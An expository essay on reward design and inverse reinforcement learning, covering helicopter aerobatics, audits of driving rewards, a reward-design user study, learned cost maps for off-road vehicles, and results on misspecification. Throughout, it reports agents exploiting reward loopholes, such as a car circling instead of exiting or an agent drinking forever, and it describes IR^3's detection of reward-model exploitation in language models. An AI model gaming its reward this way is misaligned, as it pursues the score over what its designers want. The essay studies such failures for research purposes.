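| Aerobatics, 2008 to 2010 | Mostly inferred from demonstrations, with some advice | Chosen by the researchers | Building the simulator and inferring the path |

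Two of the later manoeuvres mix these sources more freely. In an autorotation, the helicopter lands with its engine off, and the air flowing through the rotor during the descent keeps it spinning. Abbeel and colleagues took the target speeds for the descent from typical values in the pilot's flights. For the flare, which slows the helicopter near the ground, they used his best demonstration but stretched it out so that the helicopter would end with no horizontal speed. The target for the touchdown was to stay level and still. The helicopter made 25 such landings without damage.

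In "chaos", the helicopter flips repeatedly while spinning rapidly around its vertical axis. The pilot demonstrated only ordinary flips. The researchers deliberately left the spin out of the reward because they knew the controller would follow the flips regardless of where the nose pointed. They then set a spin of 320 degrees per second themselves.

*Stanford's 'autonomous' helicopters teach themselves to fly* (2008), a news report on the airshow work, attributes the stunts to helicopters that learn by watching other helicopters. The researchers' own overview, *Apprenticeship Learning for Helicopter Control*, is more specific. It says the demonstrations provided a model of the helicopter and "appropriate choices of target trajectories and reward parameters" for a standard learning or control algorithm. But in the 2006 paper, the algorithm's own reward weights were often too dangerous to fly,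 and the researchers chose safer ones by hand.

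## Could a more careful designer have written a good reward?

The helicopter researchers set most of their weights by hand and their aircraft flew very well, so a skilled and patient team could apparently do without inferred weights. The early papers offered only testimony about whether other designers could do the same. Later researchers collected evidence by checking rewards that specialists had published, watching people write rewards for a task with a known answer, and comparing a hand-tuned vehicle with one that learned from a driver. Their results show that experts often write faulty rewards, and suggest that some do so even when they have thought about the danger. But a sound hand-written reward existed in two of the best-documented cases, so the results do not show that care is useless.

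### An audit of published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues drew their 19 publications mainly from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, taking every paper they could find there on reinforcement learning for driving. The designers were specialists whose work had passed peer review. Knox and colleagues tried to reconstruct the whole problem for ten of the papers, usually by writing to the authors. Only one of the ten papers had fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a drive.

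Knox and colleagues then applied eight "sanity checks". Four of these expose a definite fault:

- shaping rewards that come with no assurance that they are safe
- a ranking of two drives that people would reverse
- a tolerance for risk that people would reject
- a loophole that shows up in the learned driving

The other four are warning signs: missing features, overlapping features, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the problem.

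Thirteen of the 19 publications used shaping rewards, for example for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues studied ten of the papers closely. Eight of those used shaping, and none of the eight separated it from the true reward or discussed whether it was safe, although Ng and colleagues had published their test for safe shaping about two decades earlier. In one case, the designers noticed that their car, in a racing game, kept to the middle of the track because the reward encouraged it to, instead of taking the best line. Knox and colleagues count this as a mild loophole.

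The reward published in 2017 with CARLA, an open driving simulator, contains a more serious error. At each step it is:

r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

Here Δd is progress along the route in metres, Δv is the change in speed in km/h, and Δc is the change in collision damage, which Knox and colleagues describe as running from 0 to 1. The last two terms are changes in the share of the car that overlaps the pavement and the opposite lane. On the 0-to-1 damage scale, the worst possible collision reduces the reward by as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes halfway receives a total reward of about 500, while a parked car receives none.

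A collision also forfeits the other 500 points because it ends the drive, so a car that can finish has good reason to avoid one. But a car certain to crash would still score more by setting off than by staying parked.

The pavement term has a different flaw. It depends on changes, so a car loses 2 points when it drives fully onto the pavement and gets them back when it returns to the road. Apart from the effect of discounting, the term gives no net penalty for the detour. The gains and losses cancel as they do in potential-based shaping, which is useful for a hint but not for a penalty that should last.

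Two of the nine rewards that Knox and colleagues could score did rank the parked car above the crash. One of them, for crossing an intersection, gives +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each step of a fifth of a second. Suppose a successful crossing takes five seconds, a crash happens halfway through, and a car that never moves runs out of time after 20 seconds. Without discounting, the totals are:

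| Outcome | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Crosses safely | 0.75 |
| Never moves | −1 |
| Crashes halfway | −10.125 |

A policy that crashes on one crossing in seven averages a reward of about −0.8, which is higher than the reward for never moving. The three outcomes are in the right order, but the collision penalty is far too small for a real road.

Knox and colleagues calculated this kind of break-even point for each of the nine rewards and compared it with human accident rates. Under the strictest reward, a car would break even while crashing 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The other eight allowed even more frequent crashes. The estimate is rough, and they say that nobody should hold the racing game to real-world standards, but the gap is so large that neither point matters much.

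Some of the designers may have kept the penalty for crashing low on purpose. A learner crashes often early in training, and a heavy penalty can teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this risk but recommend fixing the true penalty first, then training with a smaller one that rises to the true value as the driving improves. If a designer publishes only the small penalty, readers can't tell whether it was a training aid or a mistake.

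The audit is limited evidence of bad design. Knox and colleagues chose their ten papers arbitrarily, had to use judgment to decide what counted as shaping, and scored imagined drives instead of the cars' learned behaviour. Their results show that published rewards often don't match what people want from a car, but not how often those rewards produced bad driving.

Researchers behind eight of the papers told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at their rewards. In all eight cases, they had adjusted the weights or features by hand until the learned driving was satisfactory, which confirms part of what Abbeel and Ng reported in 2004.

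### Thirty people and four numbers

An audit can't show what the designers were thinking or how hard they tried. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched people as they designed rewards. Knox and two others worked on both the audit and this paper, so the two are not fully independent.

Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people from four American research universities. Each had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. Eighteen were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, five were master's students and seven were advanced undergraduates. The participants had an hour, could choose the learning algorithm and its settings, and thought aloud as they worked. Each received $40, with a $10 bonus for the ten best results.

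The task is set on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should be hungry for as few of them as possible. It is hungry whenever it did not eat on the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it then has to go to the water to drink.

A reward for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. An easy correct answer is to give 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise. All the available algorithms could learn from that reward, but 97% of the participants added some shaping, usually a bonus for not being thirsty or a penalty for being hungry.

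One participant submitted these numbers:

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1 |

An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.5 at every step without eating, even though the ranking looks sensible. To do better, it has to walk to the food, eat until it becomes thirsty (about ten steps on average) and walk back hungry and thirsty. The next table shows roughly what such a trip earns if the agent doesn't become thirsty on the way out.

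| Steps from water to food | Walking out | Eating | Walking back | Average per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 10 | −0.15 | 0.71 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 10 | −0.45 | 0.50 |

When the food is three steps away, the trip is clearly worth making. When it is nine steps away, the agent becomes thirsty before it arrives on about 61% of trips, and even the other trips earn no more per step than staying at the water. The best policy is then to drink forever, a reward loophole that comes entirely from the sizes of the numbers.

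During the session, the same participant said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. They submitted a reward of 0.5 for that state anyway. This is only one person, but the mistake is hard to explain as an oversight.

25 of the 30 participants wrote a reward that worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 wrote one that also worked when they were in opposite corners. The other 16, or 53%, had misstated the task. Booth and colleagues had made the grid smaller after the first 12 participants struggled with it, but 8 of the remaining 18 still failed.

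The participants' comments suggest why. Of the 30, 83% chose the numbers by ranking how good each state was. Only about 30% mentioned that the learner adds rewards up over time, which makes a small bonus at the water so attractive. The bicycle's designers had made a similar mistake by including a bonus that the learner could collect repeatedly.

An hour and a possible $10 bonus are not much of an incentive, and someone designing a real product would presumably test for longer. But the task was far simpler than driving. The participants did not have to choose features, and they knew exactly how Booth and colleagues would measure success. Half of them identified a specific error before at least one of their changes to the reward, so they were not just guessing.

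Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants (68%) "overfitted" their rewards. They used three standard algorithms to retest every reward each person had tried, and counted the final choice as overfitted if an earlier one did much better with any of the three. "Much better" meant a difference of 20,000 points over 5,000 rounds of training, or four more steps without hunger per 200-step round. A participant could therefore be counted as overfitting even if they had picked the best reward for their own algorithm.

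The difference was sometimes much larger. One participant abandoned a reward that gave about 28 steps without hunger per round with one of the standard algorithms, and submitted another that gave about 0.2.

In a separate test without participants, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards with a discount factor of 0.99 and again with 0.8. The two rankings of the rewards were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1. A designer who adjusts a reward by watching the results is therefore partly tuning it to the algorithm. If the agent behaves badly, the reward may be wrong, or it may be right but hard for that algorithm to learn from. Yet 92% of the 24 practitioners Booth and colleagues surveyed said they had used trial and error to design their most recent reward.

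### Hand-tuned and learned costs on real vehicles

None of this shows that demonstrations would have worked better. Some of the original researchers took up that comparison in *Apprenticeship Learning for Motion Planning with Application to Parking Lot Navigation* (2008), which applied the 2004 argument to a real robotic car. Path planners for such cars use a cost function, which is a reward with its sign reversed, to weigh factors such as the length of a route against its smoothness. Abbeel, Dolgov, Ng and Thrun wrote that good results typically required careful hand-engineering of these trade-offs, and that it was often much easier to demonstrate "a few good trajectories". Their algorithm inferred the trade-offs from the demonstrations.

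Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010) quantified the difference in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*. They worked on Crusher, a large off-road vehicle that can cross ditches, boulders and thick vegetation. Its cost function assigns a cost to each patch of ground, and the vehicle plans a route with a low total cost. The engineers had to decide, for example, how far it should drive through dense bushes to avoid a small ditch. Silver and colleagues remark that people are good at driving over such ground but not at explaining their preferences as they drive.

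Crusher used one cost function for satellite images and another for its own cameras and laser sensors. Silver and colleagues timed two ways of making a cost map from satellite images of a two-square-kilometre site. An expert working by hand needed 40 minutes to help the computer sort the terrain into classes and another 20 to set a cost for each class. Drawing example routes for the learning algorithm took 12 minutes. The researchers then measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the routes planned with each map departed from other routes that an expert had drawn.

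| Costs | Information used | Expert's time | Departure from the expert's routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | Terrain classes | 60 minutes | 0.56 |
| Learned | The same terrain classes | – | 0.52 |
| Learned | The full set of features | 12 minutes | 0.43 |

The middle row separates the benefit of learned weights from the benefit of richer features. Learning the weights for the same terrain classes, only five numbers, reduced the departure by 0.04. Using the detail that the classes left out reduced it by another 0.09. In this test, richer features helped more than better weights, and there were too many of them for a person to weight one by one.

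This measure favours the learned maps, since the algorithm trained on routes of the same kind. Two field runs were a fairer test. Crusher drove the same course with each kind of satellite map, and Silver and colleagues used its onboard cost function, which engineers had written by hand, to score the ground it crossed. With the learned map, the total cost was 23% lower on one course and 15% lower on the other, although the vehicle drove slightly further.

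The effort required differed most for the onboard cost function. Over more than three years, engineers had made 145 recorded changes to its structure and more than 300 to its parameters. Silver and colleagues estimate from these records that the work took "easily hundreds of hours". Collecting the demonstrations took a few hours and covered about three kilometres of driving. When engineers later changed the sensors' software, they could run the recorded drives through the new version instead of retuning.

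Silver and colleagues then compared the hand-tuned function with three learned versions over more than 150 kilometres. They tested each on 295 short stretches between waypoints. The number of emergency stops in the table is calculated from the published averages.

| Cost function | Safety stops | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned by hand | 8 | 3.24 |
| Learned for the long-range planner | 16 | 3.34 |
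| Learned for the short-range planner | 10 | 3.28 |
| Learned for the short-range planner, with adjusted demonstrations | 9 | 3.39 |

The last version was faster than the hand-tuned one and put less strain on the motors, with no significant difference in safety stops (nine against eight). Those counts are too small to show that the two were equally safe, but the learned version was clearly not much worse, and it had taken far less tuning.

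The version with 16 stops also learned from demonstrations. Silver and colleagues had trained it for the planner that chooses the overall route, which can follow a demonstrated path more freely than the planner that steers around obstacles. The resulting costs were too low to keep the vehicle away from obstacles. Someone who understood the planners had to find and correct the problem, so the demonstrations greatly reduced tuning but did not replace engineering.

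Silver and colleagues were testing their own method, and the estimate of a few hours also excludes the time they spent inventing it, though other projects could reuse the method. They repeated the comparison for driving styles two years later in *Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration* (2012). They again reported better performance than traditional hand tuning, with less of the expert's time, both in simulation and on a real vehicle.

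These tests support the early papers' claims about how much effort it takes to write a good reward by hand more than their claims about whether it can be done. After hundreds of hours, the engineers had a cost function with the fewest safety stops of the four. A more careful designer could therefore write a good reward for Crusher, but it took more time than most projects would want to spend.

### Would better checks and training be enough?

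Someone who holds the designer-error view could accept all of these figures and reply that the designers needed better habits. This reply has considerable merit. Comparing how a reward scores a crash and a parked car takes a few lines of arithmetic, and it would have exposed flaws in seven of the nine driving rewards. The mistake that Booth and colleagues heard most often also seems preventable with teaching. A short lesson on how rewards add up might have helped many of the people who made a bonus at the water too generous, although the study did not test this. Booth and colleagues suggest writing the reward twice, once to state the task and once to help the algorithm learn, so that adjusting the second version can't unintentionally change the first.

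A careful designer can also find reward weights without collecting driving demonstrations. Knox and colleagues propose expressing every feature in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which puts the cost of a one-in-a-million risk of death at $11.60. A designer could compare that with the cost of fuel and the value of passengers' time. Published government figures cover some of the trade-offs that Abbeel and Ng doubted they could state themselves.

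Designers can check a reward only in the situations they think to check. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a tool that searches for situations in which a draft reward is likely to fail and shows them to the designer. The tool led to better rewards than choosing situations at random or choosing those that a simple rule rated as difficult. In one useful situation it found, the draft reward made the car crash on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles. A designer who concentrated on heavy traffic would have missed this. The designers in the experiment were simulated, however, so it doesn't show how well people would use the tool.

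*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces another kind of check, a score for how closely a reward's ranking of behaviours matches a person's. The paper warns that the score may mislead designers if the person's stated preferences are not what they really believe. The score can therefore reveal that a reward fails to express those stated preferences, but not that the person has misjudged them.

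Some features are hard to define even for careful designers. Knox and colleagues tried to define progress towards the destination, starting with the share of the route completed. Under this measure, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. They much preferred the second taxi because being left halfway is often worse than staying at home. A better measure would depend on what the passenger could do at each possible stopping point, which the car is unlikely to know. They left the question open. These were specialists in reward design working on a single feature, so their trouble is better evidence that the task is hard even with care than an hour-long experiment can provide.

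A reward can also fail in a situation that its designer never considered, like the lava in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. Something similar happened on the grid, where 11 of the 25 rewards that worked in the easy layout failed in the hard one. But that task had only 12 layouts, and a designer could have tested them all. Nobody can list every situation on a public road, so a designer could never be sure that a reward was right. That does not mean every carefully written reward will fail badly. To show that no amount of care would help, researchers would need a task for which designers with ample time, training and tools kept failing. None of these studies provides one, and the grid had a correct reward that anyone could write in a few seconds.

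By 2026 some researchers had automated the trial and error. *ROOT* (2026), a paper on discovering rewards for user-specified robot behaviours, cites several systems in which a language model drafts the reward. One revises its drafts using human feedback, and another searches through a tree of alternatives. This could save many hours of tuning, but a person still has to provide a way to judge which draft is best. The dependence on the learning algorithm that Booth and colleagues measured could also affect an automated search, because a reward that does well with one algorithm may do badly with another. The grid task would be a useful test for language models, since its correct answer is known.

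Hand-written scoring remains unreliable in other fields too. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests written by programmers to decide whether an AI system has fixed a software bug. Of the 138 problems it audited, at least 82 (59.4%) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had selected problems that models often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. These errors differ from loopholes, which let unwanted work pass.

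## Does learning the reward close the loopholes or move them?

Learning the reward closes some loopholes and moves others. A demonstration can close a loophole that comes from a badly chosen weight, because the learner drops any reward under which the expert would have done badly. But someone still has to supply the features, a model of how the world responds, an assumption about how the expert's behaviour relates to her aims, and the demonstrations. A mistake in any of these can remain after learning and cause trouble later.

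By the 2020s some researchers were presenting the method specifically as an answer to loopholes. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, say that for tasks such as grasping an object safely, it is extremely difficult to write a reward that a learner can never maximise in an unintended way. They suggest learning from demonstrations as one way to avoid this problem. Abbeel and Ng had made a different argument for the method in 2004, that trade-offs are difficult to state.

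### What a demonstration rules out

The ring-road car is rewarded only for speed, so it circles past its exit for a total reward of 10 instead of leaving for 0. Suppose its designer discards that reward and records a driver who takes the exit. A driver who wanted only speed would have kept circling, so when the 2004 algorithm compares her with a circling car, it drops the speed reward without the designer having to foresee the problem.

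The replacement for the old reward depends on the features. If speed is the only one, the driver's total from the exit onwards is 0. A car that stops at the junction and stays there also totals 0, so the algorithm counts it as a perfect match. The old loophole is closed, but the car still doesn't arrive. If the designer adds a feature for arrival, the driver's totals are 0 for speed and 1 for arrival, and only a car that leaves matches both. The designer no longer has to work out that arrival must count for more than ten times as much as speed, but she still has to think of including arrival as a feature.

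A demonstration also gives little information about how to rank the outcomes the expert avoided. The reward published with the CARLA simulator scores crashing higher than staying parked. A driver who always finishes her route still scores very well under it, so her driving gives no reason to reject it. The ranking would matter only when the car could not finish.

### The pedestrians that nobody measured

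Suppose a road has two lanes in the same direction and no other traffic. Pedestrians stand close to the right-hand kerb at 40% of time steps. The expert keeps right but moves left whenever pedestrians are there. The program measures only lanes and collisions, much as in the 2004 simulator. With γ = 0.99, a value of 1 at every step adds up to 100, and the average totals are:

| Policy | Right lane | Left lane | Collisions | Close to pedestrians |
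|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move left for pedestrians, like the expert | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Move left only when the kerb is empty | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Pick a lane at the start and stay in it, choosing the right lane 60% of the time | 60 | 40 | 0 | 24 |

The three policies have the same totals for everything the program measures, so they are equally good under any weights it could learn. The guarantee in the 2004 paper applies to all of them. Recording the pedestrians' positions in the state would not help, because the reward depends only on the features.

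The 2004 algorithm could easily return the policy in the bottom row. If it starts with a car that always keeps right, the first set of weights favours the left lane, and the best policy under those weights always keeps left. A mixture of the two policies then matches the expert exactly, and the search stops.

If the program had a feature for being close to pedestrians, the policies in the second and third rows would miss the expert's total by 40 and 24, and the algorithm would keep searching until it found a policy that moved over at the right moments. Designers would not have to specify how much a pedestrian matters compared with a lane preference, which is the kind of trade-off they struggle to put into numbers. The demonstration already contained that information, which the program could not record without the feature.

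### How bad can an omission be?

Abbeel and Ng promise "graceful degradation" when the features leave something out, but they do not give the constant that sets how large the loss can be. To find it, write the true reward as

R\*(s) = w · φ(s) + e(s)

where e(s) is the part that the features leave out, and let ‖e‖ be its largest absolute value in any state. The expert's advantage over the learned policy π̃ is then:

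w · (μ_E − μ(π̃)) + E_expert[ Σₜ γᵗ e(sₜ) ] − E_learner[ Σₜ γᵗ e(sₜ) ]

The part with the weights is at most ε, the tolerance at which the algorithm stops. Each of the two sums lies between −‖e‖/(1 − γ) and ‖e‖/(1 − γ), and in the worst case they have opposite signs. Therefore:

loss ≤ ε + 2‖e‖/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, the omission can cause a loss of up to 200‖e‖. The loss is at most 2‖e‖ per step, where the factor of 2 comes from comparing two policies, and the discounted rewards add up over the equivalent of 100 steps.

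In the example, suppose each step close to a pedestrian has a true reward of −0.5. The driver who moves left at the wrong times loses 0.5 × 40 = 20 compared with the expert, and the mixture loses 12. The bound allows a loss of 100, which guarantees very little, because rewards in Abbeel and Ng's set-up lie between −1 and 1 and so no policy can trail another by more than 200.

The bound is loose here partly because e(s) is never positive. A car is always in exactly one lane, so lowering both lane weights by 0.25 lowers the learned reward by 0.25 at every step. This changes e(s) to +0.25 away from pedestrians and −0.25 beside them, and the bound falls to 50. A car that was beside pedestrians at every step, when the expert never was, would lose exactly 50, so the bound's constant can't be lowered in general.

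Abbeel and Ng point out that a designer could avoid omissions altogether by giving every combination of state and action its own feature. This would require many more demonstrations. For a tolerance of 0.05 per step and a probability of 95%, their formula, which is very conservative, gives about 400,000 demonstrations for the 64 regions of their grid and about 775 million with a feature for each of the four actions in all 16,384 cells. They left the automatic construction of features to future work.

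### Learning the features as well

*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) replaced the weighted features with a neural network that computes a cost from the robot's state. The networks in its simulated tasks had between about 3,000 and 16,000 parameters. Designers of earlier systems had needed detailed knowledge of each task. For example, one set of features for table tennis included the distance from the ball to the opponent's elbow. The new method also improved the robot's policy through trials as it learned the cost, so nobody had to supply a model of the dynamics.

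People guided a real robot's arm through 25 to 30 demonstrations of each of two tasks, putting a plate in a dish rack and pouring almonds from one cup into another. When Finn and colleagues wrote a cost function for the plate task by hand, the robot moved so aggressively that it cracked a plate. With the cost function learned from the demonstrations, it succeeded every time.

Pouring was harder. When the robot learned the cost and the policy together for each new cup position, it succeeded in 84.7% of attempts. When Finn and colleagues kept a learned cost and trained a new policy on it, the rate fell to 34%. A simpler cost without the neural network led to no successful pours.

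The fall to 34% casts some doubt on the claim that a reward is the most transferable description of a task. Finn and colleagues explain that for complex motions, the learned costs tended to explain the demonstrations only locally. They recommend keeping the policy and discarding the cost in such cases. They do not describe the failed pours, so it is unclear whether the robot had found an easy way to score well or had learned badly from a poor cost.

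Their method removed the need to invent features, but it still relied on choices made by hand. They chose the network's inputs, such as the gripper's position and speed relative to the target. They also set a fixed penalty on motor force and steered the network towards costs that fall steadily as a demonstration proceeds. They tried learning a cost directly from camera pixels, but found that the images left too many possibilities open.

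### Several rewards for the same behaviour

Hand-made features limit which rewards the learner can consider. Without them, more rewards fit the same demonstrations, which worsens the degeneracy that Ng and Russell described. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* still calls the problem "inherently ill-posed".

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts, Russell and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that even unlimited demonstrations from an optimal expert leave the reward almost completely undetermined in states she never visits. The main restriction is that going to those states must not be better, under the inferred reward, than what she did.

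For example, suppose a driver always stays on the road, and a learner settles on this reward, which depends on the car's moves as well as its position:

- 1 for each step on the road, or for returning to it
- −9 for mounting the pavement
- 2 for each further step on the pavement

With γ = 0.9, staying on the road is worth 10, while mounting the pavement and staying there is worth −9 + 0.9 × 20 = 9. The driver's choice to stay on the road is therefore the best one, so this reward explains her driving perfectly, and no amount of her driving can count against it. But suppose a car using this reward starts on the pavement, perhaps because someone parked it there. Staying is worth 20 and returning to the road is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the car drives along the pavement, exploiting a loophole that nobody wrote.

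Skalse and colleagues stress that the ambiguity is often harmless. If the car always starts on the road and the dynamics are the same as in the demonstrations, any reward that fits the demonstrations will keep it on the road. But they also prove that if the reward can depend on the next state, many methods of learning it leave it essentially undetermined wherever the dynamics change. For example, a driver on dry roads may never skid, so her driving doesn't show how heavily the reward should penalize a skid in the rain.

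This qualifies Russell's argument that rewards carry over to new circumstances. In the earlier wet-road example, the machine waited behind the truck because a person had supplied two features, speed and short gaps, that kept their meaning in the rain. Demonstrations in several different environments can also narrow the set of possible rewards, as Skalse and colleagues note, but someone has to choose those environments.

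A designer who learns a perfect reward but trains on a faulty simulator can still end up with much the same problem as reward hacking. One policy may do better than another in the simulator but worse in the world. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that every such case can be restated as a case of reward hacking, although the reverse need not hold.

### A wrong model of the driver

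To infer a reward from behaviour, the learner needs an assumption about how the reward leads to the behaviour. The simplest is that the expert always acts optimally. A common alternative, Boltzmann rationality, is that the expert makes mistakes, but makes them less often when they would lose more reward.

Skalse and Abate (2022) asked in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* how wrong the learner's assumptions about the expert can be before it infers a reward whose best policies differ from those of the true reward. They found that the assumption of optimality is not robust to any error. Boltzmann rationality is robust to a good deal of error, as long as the expert still takes the best action most often. Neither is robust to a wrong discount factor, which they found surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

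The driver behind the truck shows how this can happen. Overtaking gains her half a unit of speed per step but exposes her to one step of danger. Suppose her discount factor is 0.99 and her weight on danger is −20. The extra speed is worth 50 to her, so she overtakes. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.9 calculates that the speed is worth only 5 to her, and concludes that her weight on danger must lie between −5 and 0.

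Suppose the machine settles on −3 and then comes up behind a truck ten steps before its exit. It calculates that the extra speed is worth about 3.3, which is more than 3, so it pulls out. The driver would have valued the extra speed at about 4.8, far less than 20, and waited.

These 2022 results require the learned reward to have exactly the same best policies as the true one, so they leave open whether a nearly correct discount factor would do much harm. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between the two rewards instead, and still concluded that a very mild error in the assumption can lead to a very large error in the reward.

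People also depart from these assumptions in familiar ways. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. A perfectly rational person would do it on the first day or never. After she had put it off for six days, a program that modeled her as rational apart from random mistakes assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task, while a program that allowed for procrastination never assigned that a high probability.

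An observer can be just as wrong about what the expert knew or could do. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A program that assumes she knew it was closed would infer that she wanted a walk. If a driver passes close to a pedestrian she hasn't seen, a program that assumes she saw the pedestrian would infer that she doesn't mind being close. A program that assumes the careful drivers in the 2004 simulator could have braked might infer that they left the road because they liked driving on the verge.

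Much of this matters less if the aim is only to do as well as the expert. The 2004 guarantee holds whether or not she is rational, so an apprentice that matches a procrastinator's totals, including the effects of her delays, will score about as well as she does. The assumption that she is rational becomes important when the designer wants to know what she values, or wants a machine that can pursue the same aims elsewhere, as closing a loophole in an unfamiliar situation requires.

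### Rewards learned from judgements

A designer can also learn a reward by asking people to compare two examples of behaviour. These comparisons can cover what a good driver's demonstrations leave out, since a person can say that a parked car is better than a crash even if no expert ever demonstrates either. Skalse and colleagues show that under ideal conditions, such comparisons determine the reward for every move possible in the environment. These conditions are demanding, because people must make unlimited comparisons, including comparisons of short fragments of behaviour, and their errors must follow a known pattern.

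Developers of language models commonly train a separate network, called a reward model, on judgements of answers, and then train the language model to score well on it. *IR$^3$* (2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning to detect and repair the exploitation of such rewards. The method compares a language model's behaviour before and after it is trained on the reward, and infers a reward that would account for the change. A person can then look for the parts of the inferred reward that encourage exploitation.

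The inferred reward could itself be wrong, for all the reasons above, so *IR$^3$* tests the method on cases where the true reward is known. It treats five existing reward models as the truth, starts from the language model Llama-2-7B, and compares the inferred reward with the true one, running each test three times.

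## Did the early papers concede that loopholes were a research problem?

The papers of 2000 and 2004 do not describe inverse reinforcement learning as a response to loopholes, though researchers now use it to look for exploits in reward models. Abbeel and Ng granted in 2004 that capable people struggle to write rewards. A reader can extend that admission to loopholes, but they did not do so themselves. Russell and Abbeel explicitly treated loopholes as a research problem in 2017, in a paper they wrote with younger colleagues.

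### The argument for a concession

The case that the early authors conceded the point has four steps:

1. Competent, careful engineers said they could not confidently write a reward for driving.
2. A hand-written reward can therefore fail without anyone having been careless.
3. Loopholes are one of the ways in which hand-written rewards fail.
4. Loopholes therefore call for research, and telling designers to take more care is not enough.

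Abbeel and Ng did concede that writing a reward by hand can be difficult, but they hedged. They doubted they could write the reward "confidently", and they claimed difficulty for many problems, but not all. They do not report trying and failing to write a driving reward. A year earlier, Ng had helped write a hovering reward by hand, and the helicopter that learned from it flew more steadily than a trained pilot. The admission is most convincing for tasks like driving, where many aims compete.

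Careful people can also fail at a hard task. The designers of the simulated bicycle rewarded something sensible and discovered the danger only by running the experiment. But people also make careless mistakes on hard tasks. A few lines of arithmetic would have exposed the flaw in the published driving rewards that scored a crash higher than staying parked.

The argument is weakest on loopholes. Hand-written rewards do have them, but Abbeel and Ng may not have conceded this. The abstract of their 2004 paper gives one reason a reward is hard to write: the designer must specify "exactly how different desiderata should be traded off". A designer who gets the trade-off wrong may end up with a car that overtakes too eagerly. A loophole would instead let the car collect its reward without making the journey, and Abbeel and Ng describe nothing like that in their abstract or introduction.

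The ring-road car circles forever when arrival has a weight of 5 but takes the exit when the weight is 11, so anyone who grants that weights are hard to choose has also granted that this loophole is hard to avoid. This reasoning doesn't cover a designer who never thought of arrival, because Abbeel and Ng assume that the features are already known. Even where the inference is sound, it is the reader's, since people don't always draw every conclusion that follows from what they write.

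Finally, loopholes that are hard to avoid need research only if better training or a good checklist isn't enough. The strongest evidence that Ng and Russell thought research was needed is their 1999 paper on reward shaping, written with Daishi Harada before either paper on inverse reinforcement learning. They called the loopholes that shaping can cause "bugs", a programmer's word for mistakes, but still proved a theorem about them. However, the theorem covers only loopholes that come from added rewards.

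### Three readings

The most generous reading is that the early papers conceded the problem without stating it. Russell had warned about exploitable measures in 1995, and he and Ng proved their theorem four years later. Abbeel and Ng cite that theorem where they say that people tweak a reward "until the desired behavior is obtained", which implies that earlier versions produced undesired behaviour. Their footnote about happiness, an aim that is easy to name but hard to write as a formula, also supports this reading, since a loophole is only possible when the formula differs from the aim. Abbeel and Ng may have left loopholes out because everyday driving illustrated their point more simply.

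That is a plausible guess about what they believed, but the text offers little support for it. Abbeel and Ng do not say which part of the 1999 paper they had in mind. Ng had written about loopholes five years before, so it would also be odd for him to rely on them without mentioning one.

On a narrower reading, Abbeel and Ng conceded only that trade-offs are hard to state. This fits almost everything in their paper. Their examples are of competing considerations, their algorithm learns weights for features that someone else supplies, and their simulated drivers have different priorities. It fits less well with their list of considerations in driving, which ends with "and so on", and with the footnote on happiness, where they admit that the right features may themselves be hard to find. But their method does nothing to complete the list or find the features, so these look like admissions in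 passing.

The early papers can also be read as conceding nothing and presenting the method as a way to save designers' time. The phrase about tweaking "until the desired behavior is obtained" can also support this reading, since it implies that tweaking eventually works. Abbeel and Ng complain that hand-writing rewards is a barrier to wider use of the technology, which could mean only that it takes too much work. Their own group treated hand-writing as tiresome but possible. When the inferred weights proved unsafe on the helicopter in 2006, the researchers went back to choosing weights themselves and needed about an hour for the flip.

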